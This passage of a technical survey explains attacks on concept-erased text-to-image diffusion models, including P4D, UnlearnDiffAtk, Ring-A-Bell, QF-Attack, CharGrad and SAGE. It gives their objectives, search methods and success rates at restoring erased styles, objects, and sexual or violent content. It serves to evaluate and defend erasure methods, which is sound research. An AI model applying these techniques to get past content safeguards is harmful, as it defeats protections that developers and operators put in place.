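The two losses are closely related. Write $a$ for the intact model's prediction and $b$ for the erased model's. Then

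$$\lVert \epsilon - b \rVert^2 = \lVert \epsilon - a \rVert^2 + \lVert a - b \rVert^2 + 2\,(\epsilon - a)\cdot(a - b)$$

The left side is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss, and the second term on the right is P4D's. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the candidate prompt. If the intact model were a perfect denoiser, it would predict the average of all the noise that could have led to $z_t$, and the last term would average to zero over many target images. Both attacks would then rank candidate prompts the same way. In practice, each search uses a single target image, so the last term remains, and UnlearnDiffAtk may also select a prompt that fits incidental details of that image.

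### How P4D finds real tokens

P4D avoids both failures in the "barn" and "chapel" example, where mapping an embedding back to a token either undid the search's progress or landed on a token with a higher loss. It keeps two versions of the prompt, one continuous and one made of the nearest real tokens. The attacker computes the loss and its gradient on the real tokens but applies the gradient to the continuous version. Small steps can therefore accumulate until the nearest token changes, and the attacker always computes the loss for a prompt that someone could type.

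Chin and colleagues ran 3,000 of these updates per prompt. They generated a picture every 50 updates and kept the prompt whose picture most resembled the target image. One version of P4D writes a new prompt of 16 tokens, and the other inserts a new token after every third token of the original prompt.

They tested both versions on ESD models that could no longer draw cars or French horns, using only prompts that worked on the intact model and failed on the erased one. A prompt counted as a success if any of three pictures showed the object. The 16-token version recovered the car for 40% of the prompts and the horn for 63%, compared with 5% and 0.5% for sixteen random tokens. All the horn prompts had the same wording and differed only in their random seeds, so that result covers only one wording.

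### From denoising error to classifier

Zhang and colleagues developed UnlearnDiffAtk by treating the erased model as an image classifier. Two earlier papers, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), had shown that a text-to-image model can label pictures without extra training. The user adds noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise given each candidate label, and picks the label with the lowest average error.

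The justification is Bayes' rule. For a picture $x$ and candidate prompts $c_1, c_2, \dots$,

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ factors cancel, leaving $p(x \mid c)$, the probability that the model generates this picture from this prompt. A diffusion model can't compute this probability in one pass, but training raises a lower bound on its logarithm. At each step, the bound compares two normal distributions with the same variance, and this comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means. Truong and colleagues show that this squared distance is a multiple of the squared noise error.

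The simple denoising error leaves out those multiples, so its negative only approximates the log-probability. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the same approximation and estimates the error from repeated random draws of noise. Writing $d(c)$ for the average error with prompt $c$ gives

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp(-d(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-d(c_j))}$$

Suppose the picture shows a church, and the error is 1.2 for "a church" and 1.7 for "a barn". Then exp(−1.2) is 0.301 and exp(−1.7) is 0.183, so the probability of "a church" is 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.183), or 62%. Errors of 11.2 and 11.7 would also give 62%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the errors.

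Real errors give much more extreme probabilities. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, and the error adds up over all of them. If one prompt's error is lower by 0.001 per number, the total difference is about 16, which makes the odds more than ten million to one. The classifier uses only the ranking of these probabilities, which are not realistic measures of confidence.

To turn the classifier into an attack, Zhang and colleagues look for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model would most confidently assign to the target image. Maximizing that probability is the same as minimizing

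$$\sum_j \exp\big(d(c') - d(c_j)\big)$$

This sum would be expensive to compute, since it needs an error for every alternative prompt $c_j$, and it isn't obvious which alternatives to include. Zhang and colleagues remove them with a convexity bound. The exponential function is convex, so its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The difference $d(c') - d(c_j)$ lies halfway between $2d(c')$ and $-2d(c_j)$, so

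$$\exp\big(d(c') - d(c_j)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\big(2d(c')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\big(-2d(c_j)\big)$$

The last term doesn't contain $c'$, so the attacker can ignore it. The term before it is smallest when $d(c')$ is smallest. The attacker therefore minimizes the ordinary denoising error over the prompt.

### Whether the classifier adds anything

The bound is loose. With errors of 1.2 and 1.7, its left side is 0.61 and its right side is about 5.5. Minimizing a loose bound doesn't always minimize the quantity it bounds, so the looseness could have been a weakness in the derivation.

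The simplification is exact, so the bound is unnecessary. Since $\exp(d(c') - d(c_j))$ equals $\exp(d(c'))$ times $\exp(-d(c_j))$, the attacker can take $\exp(d(c'))$ outside the sum. The remaining sum is a fixed positive number, however many alternatives it includes, so the prompt with the lowest denoising error also minimizes the original sum. Zhang and colleagues show this in an appendix for two classes, and the same algebra covers any fixed list of alternatives.

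The other classes therefore have no effect on which prompt the attack selects, and its objective is the model's own training loss with the prompt as the variable. This objective can be formulated without a classifier. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) traces the same loss to Concept Inversion, an earlier attack that learns an embedding for a new token. Chin and colleagues also used it as a baseline for P4D.

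The classifier gives a reason to expect the objective to work, because if the lowest error usually identifies an image's correct label, a prompt with a low error probably describes the target image. But the evidence comes from intact models and ordinary labels, whereas the attack uses an erased model and odd strings of tokens. The error is also more informative at some steps than at others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of these classifiers' biases, uses only steps 800 to 999, the noisiest fifth, when it tests for attributes.

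A low error also doesn't show which part of the picture the prompt describes. A candidate prompt can lower the error on a church picture by describing the hill and the sky. An objective that compared the picture with the same scene without the church might isolate the concept, but neither attack uses one.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues compared the two attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had erased a concept. For Van Gogh's style, they used 50 prompts and tested four erasure methods. For objects, they chose four easily distinguished classes, such as the tench, a freshwater fish. They had GPT-4 write 50 prompts for each class and checked that the intact model could draw them. A standard image classifier judged the objects. For the style, only a first-place ranking counts as a success. The table repeats the five pairs of results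 given earlier and adds P4D's results.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style | Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| Van Gogh's style | Concept ablation | 12% | 68% | 77% |
| Van Gogh's style | Unified concept editing | 62% | 98% | 94% |
| Church | ESD | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 48% | 54% |
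| Tench | ESD | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute | Forget-Me-Not | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Tench | Forget-Me-Not | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | Forget-Me-Not | 40% | 98% | 98% |

Both attacks recover far more than the plain prompts do. The differences between the attacks are small. The 32% and 30% for Van Gogh's style against ESD are 16 and 15 successes out of 50, and by the looser top-three count P4D is ahead, 78% to 76%. Over the four objects that ESD erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 87 times in 200 and P4D 76 times, a gap that could be chance. (The 77% for concept ablation must be a misprint if each prompt produced one picture, since 50 pictures can only give even percentages.)

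Adding random text to prompts is a stronger baseline than using the prompts unchanged. On a model that had unlearned sexual content, unchanged prompts succeeded 20% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 76%. When Zhang and colleagues put random tokens in front of each prompt, with up to 40 tries, they succeeded 58% of the time. This was about two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's improvement over unchanged prompts, and it required no gradients. They did not report this test for Van Gogh's style or the objects.

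### Where the target image comes from

The search in UnlearnDiffAtk needs no auxiliary model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the whole attack that way. But in their main experiments, they generated the target images once, before the search, with the intact Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model that P4D uses. The information about what a church looks like therefore still came from the intact model.

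To test whether the source of the target images matters, they generated new ones with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and attacked the same ESD models, which derive from version 1.4. The success rate for churches stayed at 60%. For Van Gogh's style, it rose from 32% to 34%, and from 76% to 82% by the top-three count. The target image therefore doesn't have to come from the erased model's predecessor, though version 2.1 is still an intact diffusion model from the same family.

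Pictures from the internet would be a better test, because they need no generator. Zhang and colleagues also tried this and describe the success rate as competitive, but they show only one example for each of two concepts, which is too few to tell how often it works. In one example, a painting found online guided the search to a prefix that brought back Van Gogh's style for the prompt "wheatfield with crows by vincent van gogh".

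An attacker can probably use a picture instead of the intact model when the concept is a famous painter or a common object. The picture still has to show the concept, which could be a problem for an auditor testing for something rare or private.

### Is the objective or the search more important?

Chin and colleagues tested a baseline that used UnlearnDiffAtk's objective, and it did much worse than P4D. On an ESD model with sexual content erased, the baseline succeeded for 27% of prompts, against 51% for the 16-token version of P4D. They concluded that combining information from the intact and erased models makes the search more effective. Zhang and colleagues later found that their own attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, did slightly better than P4D without using the intact model. But they gave P4D the same short prefix as UnlearnDiffAtk instead of its usual 16 tokens, and UnlearnDiffAtk averages the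 error over 50 sampled steps.

Beerens and colleagues compared the UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D losses more cleanly by using each to optimize embeddings directly, with the same optimizer and training pictures, so neither attack had to find real tokens. On an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, attacks with either loss succeeded 99.8% of the time. On one with churches erased, the success rate was 95.6% with UnlearnDiffAtk's loss and 100% with P4D's. The gap for churches was much larger on Scissorhands, an erasure method that also damages image quality, with rates of 23% for UnlearnDiffAtk's loss and 65% for P4D's.

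The same authors then kept P4D's loss and changed only how the search chooses tokens. Their method, RECORD, works on one position in the prompt at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 64 tokens from the vocabulary, tries each of them, and accepts the best one only if the loss falls on a fixed set of noisy images. After 20 passes through a 64-token prompt, the success rates were:

| Concept erased with ESD | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
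|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Church | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| Parachute | 0.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 44.6% |

These figures are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 30% and 32%, because Beerens and colleagues gave every attack 64 free tokens, while UnlearnDiffAtk normally adds three tokens to a prompt that already names the style. They also used a different judge, a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that chose among 50 painters. But within their experiments, the same loss on the same erased model produced 6.6% with P4D's search, 64% with RECORD's, and 99.8% when the search could use any embedding. For ESD, the difficulty of finding real tokens mattered much more than the choice between the two objectives.

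### Newer models and newer tests

In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on erased versions of FLUX.1-dev. Flux models use a transformer and a different text encoder, T5. They predict a velocity, which is the direction between picture and noise, instead of the noise itself. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the erased painter. ReFlux, the paper's own attack, changes some of the model's weights instead of the prompt. EraseAnything is an erasure method made for Flux.

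| Erased style | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Concept ablation | 2% | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 0% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Van Gogh | EraseAnything | 0% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Picasso | Concept ablation | 0% | 58% | 74% | 68% |
| Picasso | ESD | 0% | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Picasso | EraseAnything | 0% | 8% | 10% | 14% |

Jiang and colleagues write that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux, but in their results one of these, UnlearnDiffAtk, beats ReFlux in three of the six rows. It also nearly matches ReFlux on objects such as cars erased with concept ablation (98.6% against 99.1%), though they report that its images were often corrupted. Van Gogh's style was much harder to recover from ESD on Flux than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They give no style results for Flux before erasure, so part of the difference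 may be that Flux already imitated him less recognizably.

A prompt computed on one model may not be a good test of another. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) applied UnlearnDiffAtk prompts to concept-erased versions of SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion. Unified concept editing, which had been weak against ordinary prompts, was among the most resistant methods, and SAEUron, which had been strong, did worse. *Concept Acupuncturist* attributes this to poor transfer between models and recommends a test made specifically for SDXL-Turbo.

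UnlearnDiffAtk remains a standard test of concept erasure. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, reports success rates with and without it. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) follows its protocol on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 300 to 900 prompt-seed pairs for each concept, about six times as many as the original. Some developers train their models against such attacks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Receler* with a loss like P4D's. AdvUnlearn is another defence of this kind, but *AEGIS* (2026) reports that it still fails against UnlearnDiffAtk.

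Testing with more seeds matters because UnlearnDiffAtk's protocol keeps each prompt's seed fixed, so it can miss failures that appear with other seeds. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in one test may bring the concept back from different starting noise.

Both attacks also search for the concept only through the prompt. As *TINA+* (2026) argues, a failed search therefore doesn't show that the model has lost its visual knowledge of the concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes a test without a prompt search. Partway through denoising, the auditor inserts a latent that already carries some information about the concept, then checks whether the erased model completes the picture.

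## Text encoders as guides

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk run the erased denoiser to compute each gradient. An attacker can avoid this by searching with the text encoder alone. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the picture only through its text vectors, so an attacker who moves those vectors far enough will usually change the picture. One pass through the encoder gives the vectors for any candidate prompt, and the attacker doesn't need to generate a picture until the search is over.

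The distance between two prompts' vectors in the encoder doesn't show how the denoiser will respond to the change. A small shift in one direction might replace a bicycle with something else, while a large shift in another might leave the picture almost the same. The encoder therefore gives the attacker a less accurate signal, but one that takes much less computation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues contrast this approach with ATM, an attack that runs a classifier on the finished picture and has to backpropagate the gradient through the whole generation process.

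### Moving a prompt away from its meaning

QF-Attack adds a word of five characters to the end of a prompt. If $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the prompt with the added word and $\tau$ the text encoder, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(\tau(x), \tau(x')\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

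For example, suppose the text vector for "a bicycle against a brick wall" has only three numbers. The first two describe the bicycle and the third describes the wall. (Real text vectors are much longer and don't separate objects this neatly.) The attacker compares two candidate suffixes:

| Prompt | Text vector | Similarity to the original | Similarity on the first two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
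| Original | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With suffix A | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| With suffix B | (2, 1, −2) | 0.11 | 1.00 |

All three vectors have length 3. For suffix A, the similarity is (2 × −1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2) / (3 × 3) = 4/9, or 0.44. The attacker would choose suffix B because its similarity is lower. But suffix B changes only the number for the wall, so the picture may well still show a bicycle.

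### Removing a single object

An attacker who wants to remove the bicycle and keep the wall has to know which numbers in the vector belong to the bicycle. Zhuang and colleagues find them in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes ten simple scenes that all end with the object, such as "The sun set over the horizon and a bicycle".
2. The attacker deletes the object from each sentence, encodes both versions and subtracts one vector from the other.
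3. The attacker keeps a position in the vector only if the differences there nearly always have the same sign. With ten sentences and the threshold that Zhuang and colleagues used, all ten signs must agree. If the signs were random, only about one position in 512 would pass.

The targeted attack minimizes the cosine similarity over only the remaining positions, called "steerable key dimensions". In the example, it would use only the first two numbers and choose suffix A.

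This method identifies which positions matter, but not the direction in which to change them. Knowing the positions is enough to remove an object, since any large change there may work. Adding a particular object or style also requires knowing the direction.

### How well the suffixes work

Zhuang and colleagues tested three ways of searching for the five characters. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that selects tokens. The second is a greedy search, which picks the characters that lower the similarity most. The third is a genetic algorithm, which scores a group of candidates, creates new ones by randomly changing (mutating) them, and repeats. They ran the genetic algorithm with 20 candidates for 50 rounds, so one search takes about 1,000 evaluations of the text encoder and none of the denoiser.

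They then generated ten pictures for each of 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how well the pictures matched a text, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text vectors. Lower scores are better for the attacker. The text was the original prompt for the untargeted attack and a short phrase naming the object for the targeted attack.

| Suffix | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
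|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

The genetic algorithm lowered the score by 0.074, about twelve times as much as random characters did. The attack therefore depends on the search, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues' survey describes the five characters as random. The genetic algorithm uses no gradients, yet it did better than the gradient-based method.

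These scores are averages, and Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many pictures lost the object. They also claim that the targeted attack leaves the rest of the picture largely intact, but the score covers only the object, and their evidence for this claim is eight examples. They don't report whether the untargeted attack would have removed the object just as well.

It is also hard to explain why a particular suffix works. One suffix for the bicycle prompt produced pictures that resembled a robot. Because the suffix began with "E" and came right after the word "wall", Zhuang and colleagues suspected a link to the film *WALL-E*. But adding only "E" or "WALLE" left the score at about 0.29, the same as with no suffix, whereas the full suffix lowered it to 0.22.

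### A direction for a painting style

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) uses similar sentence pairs to bring back a concept that a developer has erased. Ring-A-Bell averages the full differences between the vectors, instead of only their signs, into a concept direction. For Van Gogh's style, the researchers had ChatGPT write landscape prompts and added "with Van Gogh style" to a copy of each.

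With $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for the versions with and without the style, the direction is

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(p_i^+) - \tau(p_i^-)\big]$$

Here is the calculation for two pairs, with two-number vectors:

| Prompt | Without the style | With the style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lake at dawn | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.3, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| A pine forest | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.3, 1.7) | (0.1, 0.8) |

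The average difference is (0.2, 0.7). Subtracting removes most of what is specific to the lake or the forest, and averaging reduces what remains.

The attacker adds this direction to the vector of another prompt $p$, multiplied by a strength $\eta$, and searches for real tokens whose vector is close to the result:

$$\min_{p'}\ \big\lVert \tau(p') - \big(\tau(p) + \eta\,\hat c\big) \big\rVert^2$$

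If "a wheat field" has the vector (0.8, 0.5) and $\eta$ is 0.9, the target is (0.98, 1.13). A string of tokens with the vector (0.9, 1.0) has a squared distance of 0.02 from the target, and one with (0.6, 1.4) has 0.22, so the search would rank the first string higher. Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm that starts from 200 random prompts. For Van Gogh's style, they used $\eta = 0.9$ and prompts of 38 tokens.

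The search can succeed without recovering the usual wording because very different prompts can have similar vectors. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took the CLIP vectors of 100 captions and searched for tokens that would reproduce them. The vectors of the resulting strings had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, but the strings contained only 34% of the original words.

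### Why a close match may not be enough

Hsu and colleagues reason that erasure breaks the link between a concept and its usual words but may leave indirect associations in place. Ring-A-Bell is meant to find prompts that use those associations.

However, matching an ordinary prompt exactly would not help. If the new tokens had the same vectors as "a wheat field with Van Gogh style", the erased model would generate the same image for both prompts, and its developer has trained it not to use the style for that prompt. A Ring-A-Bell prompt can only do better if its vectors differ from those of the plain prompt in a way that the erasure doesn't cover. This could happen because $\eta$ moves the target further along the concept direction, or because the tokens match the target only approximately. The attacker can't learn from the text encoder which differences will work, since the developer made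 the change in the denoiser.

Hsu and colleagues show pictures in which Ring-A-Bell restores Van Gogh's style after ESD, concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not have erased it, but they give no success rates for this. They also tested 95 prompts on an ESD model with sexual content erased. The original prompts succeeded 13% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 36%. QF-Attack succeeded 6% of the time, though its method is better suited to removing content than to restoring it. P4D reached 21% when Hsu and colleagues ran it, even though it had the erased model's weights.

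The attack's success rate also varied with prompt length and search method. On the same ESD model, the rate was 36% with 16-token prompts and 20% with 77-token prompts, although a longer prompt gives the search more freedom to match the target vector. For violent content, the longest prompts worked best. Replacing the genetic algorithm with PeZ, a gradient-based search for tokens, lowered the rate on ESD from 36% to 12%, but raised it from 35% to 57% on a model protected by a negative prompt, which lists content to avoid during generation.

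*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports Ring-A-Bell success rates between 13% and 83%, depending on the removal method. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without using the erased model, so it can't adapt them to the method.

### Replacing single characters

Some attacks alter characters inside a word instead of adding new tokens. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) studied homoglyphs, characters from different scripts that look alike. Swapping one for another can change the picture, though a reader may not notice the difference in the prompt. The early experiments relied on manual trials. Kou, Pei and colleagues replaced these with an automatic search, CharGrad, in *Character As Pixels* (2023).

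To make the prompt "two brown dogs" produce dogs of another colour, for example, CharGrad replaces characters in "brown" and submits the altered prompt to the victim model. It then uses CLIP to check whether the new picture matches "brown" less well, relative to the rest of the prompt, than the original picture did. It tests five alternatives this way for each character it optimizes.

CharGrad uses a text encoder and the results of these five tests to choose the next character. Single characters have no meaning that an encoder could compare, so CharGrad represents each replacement by the shift it causes in the vectors of the word and of the whole prompt. It combines the shifts from the tests, giving more weight to replacements that worked well and looked similar. It then picks the character whose shift is closest in direction to the combined shift.

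CharGrad's encoder can be BERT, a language model that is not part of Stable Diffusion. The attack therefore needs to query the victim model but does not need any of its components, whereas QF-Attack needs the victim's own encoder or a close copy. This difference in access may be why Truong and colleagues label the two attacks differently.

On 1,000 photo captions from the COCO dataset, CharGrad changed 17% of the characters in the attacked word, compared with 25% for LeapAttack, the strongest competing method. CharGrad used between 92 and 220 queries per prompt on average, depending on how many times it refined the result. Kou and colleagues' measure of effectiveness is based on the same CLIP score that guides the search, which probably favours CharGrad.

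### When the victim's encoder is different

QF-Attack and Ring-A-Bell assume that the attacker's text encoder is identical or similar to the victim's. Zhuang and colleagues tested QF-Attack only with identical encoders, because their search used CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

SDXL uses that encoder together with a larger version of CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both encoders by minimizing the average similarity between the original and perturbed vectors. They changed only one or two characters per caption and excluded changes that created a new English word. With two characters changed, SDXL generated completely different images for two of the first five test captions, so adding a second encoder is not enough to stop an attacker with access to both.

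Less evidence exists about prompts computed on one version of CLIP and used on another. Hsu and colleagues note that erased models with different CLIP versions produced similar images from identical prompts, but they illustrate this with a single pair of prompts. They also tried selected Ring-A-Bell prompts on online services, editing them by hand where necessary. For sexual content, they changed about one token per prompt for a hosted version of SDXL and about 37 for Midjourney. The services' filters made many of these changes necessary, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a different encoder.

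A developer can also change the encoder deliberately. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder so that a prompt with one altered character produces nearly the same vector as the original prompt did before fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts keep roughly their old vectors, so an existing denoiser can use the new encoder without retraining. On attacked prompts, SDXL's pictures matched their captions better with the new encoders than with the originals.

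They trained the encoder against changes to characters and did not test changes to whole tokens, which Ring-A-Bell relies on. Their caption experiment gives some reason to think the fine-tuned encoder would help against token changes too. With it, the search recovered 46% of the original words instead of 34%. If the same holds for Ring-A-Bell, its prompts would contain more of the concept's usual words, and a prompt filter could catch them more easily.

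### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

Many newer models don't rely on CLIP alone. *oboro* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with Google's language model T5, while Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Gemma, a more recent language model. According to *TEA* (2026), FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP to produce one vector for the whole prompt and T5 to produce a vector for each token. An attacker who uses only CLIP can't compute the T5 vectors.

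T5 is public, so the attacker could compute a concept direction with it instead. Jiang and colleagues tried this with 50 of Ring-A-Bell's sentence pairs and looked up the words closest to the resulting direction. The words were related to the concept with CLIP but made no sense with T5. They say this is because CLIP's vectors reflect individual words while T5's reflect whole sentences, and they conclude that Ring-A-Bell can't be transferred directly to Flux. But Ring-A-Bell compares the vectors of whole prompts, so a test with single words is only indirect evidence that the search would fail.

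Ring-A-Bell prompts have had high success rates on some of these models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted the attack to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The paper's defence reduced the attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 58% to 25%. Flux was less vulnerable even without the defence, but *TEA* reports a 72% success rate on FLUX.1-dev with no concept erased.

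A high rate on an intact model doesn't prove that the text vectors transferred. An intact model can draw the concept when a prompt names it, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts often contain the concept's own words. Hsu and colleagues found that three of the services they tested blocked nearly all the prompts until the researchers edited those words. T5 can process such words even if it can't interpret the rest of the string. A better test would remove the concept's words from the prompts, or compare the results with those of a plain prompt that names the concept.

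Results on erased models are more relevant but harder to interpret. *TEA* removes a concept by retraining only the text encoders. Putting the CLIP and T5 encoders it had retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, with no further training, reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 72% to 48%. The 48% rate was so different from those for the other two sets of attack prompts that the researchers inspected the pictures before treating it as a failure of erasure. The experiment also shows that defences, like attacks, can transfer between models that share encoders.

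Researchers often test new models with prompts from older attacks. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), for example, uses existing sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts with 16, 38 and 77 tokens to test erasure in flow-matching models, which include Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. If the prompts were optimized for CLIP, a low success rate could mean that the erasure worked or that the prompts don't suit the new model's encoders. Running the same prompts on the model before erasure would help to distinguish these explanations, as would optimizing new prompts against the model's own encoders.

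Services that rewrite prompts are also hard to attack this way. The language model that does the rewriting would probably drop a meaningless five-character word or turn a string of fragments into an ordinary sentence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that added noise words are easy to detect even without rewriting. Prompts in ordinary language are more likely to survive, which may be one reason the automatic attacks on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney used a language model to write their prompts.

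## Image classifiers as guides

A search with the text encoder alone ends before any picture exists, so the attacker can't tell during the search whether the picture has changed. An image classifier gives more direct evidence. It takes a finished picture and returns a probability for each category on a list, such as "cat" or "tractor". An attacker who wants a tractor can score each candidate prompt $p$ with the cross-entropy loss:

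$$L(p) = -\log C_y\big(G(p, z)\big)$$

$G(p,z)$ is the picture the model generates from prompt $p$ and starting noise $z$, and $C_y$ is the probability of the wanted category $y$. The loss is 1.61 if the probability of "tractor" is 0.2, and 0.69 if it is 0.5. An attacker who wants to remove an object looks for prompts that lower the probability of that object's category.

### From the score back to the prompt

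To find out how the prompt should change, the attacker follows the loss backwards through every network that produced the picture. With $e$ for the prompt's token embeddings, $c$ for its text vectors, $z_0$ for the finished latent and $I$ for the picture, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial c}\cdot\frac{\partial c}{\partial e}$$

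The classifier supplies only $\partial L/\partial I$. The other factors come from the image decoder, the denoiser and the text encoder, in that order.

Suppose the embedding, text vector, latent, pixel and loss are each a single number. Raising the embedding by 1 raises the text vector by 0.5, each unit increase in the text vector raises the latent by 2, each unit increase in the latent raises the pixel by 3, and each unit increase in the pixel lowers the loss by 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the embedding is then 0.5 × 2 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. An attacker who has only the classifier knows the −0.1, and so knows how the pixel should change but not which prompt would change it. The method therefore needs white-box access to the diffusion model, even though the classifier is a separate network that anyone can download.

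The denoiser's factor takes the most computation, because the denoiser runs at every step. But the text vectors also enter at every step, so a gradient can reach them by passing back through only the last few. The starting noise enters only at the beginning, so its gradient has to pass back through every step and may shrink to almost nothing.

The attacker still has to turn the result into real tokens. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), which introduced the ATM attack, uses Gumbel-Softmax for this. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice of a token with weights over many tokens, which the attacker can adjust smoothly using the gradient. ATM computes its prompts on Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier, and the paper then tests them on other generators.

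An attacker without the diffusion model's weights can still use the classifier's score. They submit a prompt, classify the picture that comes back, and keep the prompt if the score improves. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) does this for four-token prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ResNet18, a small standard classifier. The search tries up to 5,000 prompts, or 10,000 for the hardest task. At 25 denoising steps per picture, 5,000 prompts take 125,000 steps.

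### Ordinary prompts that lose the object

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, used gradients from classifiers to look for ordinary English prompts that a model gets wrong. Their method, SAGE, starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and adds one word at a time:

1. A language model, LLaMA, proposes at least 100 words that could come next.
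2. The search puts two free embeddings after the prompt, one for the next word and one for the word after that. It adjusts both for up to 100 iterations.
3. SAGE adds the proposed word whose embedding is closest to the first free embedding, then repeats the process until the sentence is complete or it has added ten words.

The second embedding is there because a word may do no harm by itself but make the model easier to mislead with the word that follows. The search tries to maximize

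$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big(1 - 2P_i(I)\big) + \lambda \cos(e_x, e_n)$$

where $P_i(I)$ is the probability of a cat according to classifier $i$, $q$ is the number of classifiers, $e_x$ is the first free embedding and $e_n$ is the nearest proposed word. Two classifiers that give the cat 0.9 and 0.7 contribute −0.8 and −0.4. If the probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.3, the contributions become +0.8 and +0.4. The cosine term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, keeps the search close to words that make sense in the sentence. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about the sign of the classifier term. The version here is the one that fits the stated aim.)

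Liu and colleagues tested 20 common objects and ran each experiment 512 times. For every prompt SAGE found, they generated 100 pictures from random noise and counted the search as successful if more than 10 pictures were wrong. According to human raters, SAGE succeeded in 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A greedy search, which picked the proposed word with the lowest classifier score, succeeded in 6.4%. The gap suggests that gradients help a lot, since the greedy search needs none, but that search also used a single classifier and didn't look a word ahead, which may explain part of the difference.

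Some of the prompts are plain. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but replacing "and" with "fighting" left the cat out of 97% of the pictures, apparently because the model treated "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. When the prompt described a cat "chasing" dogs, 66% of the pictures failed, compared with 29% when the cat was "playing with" them.

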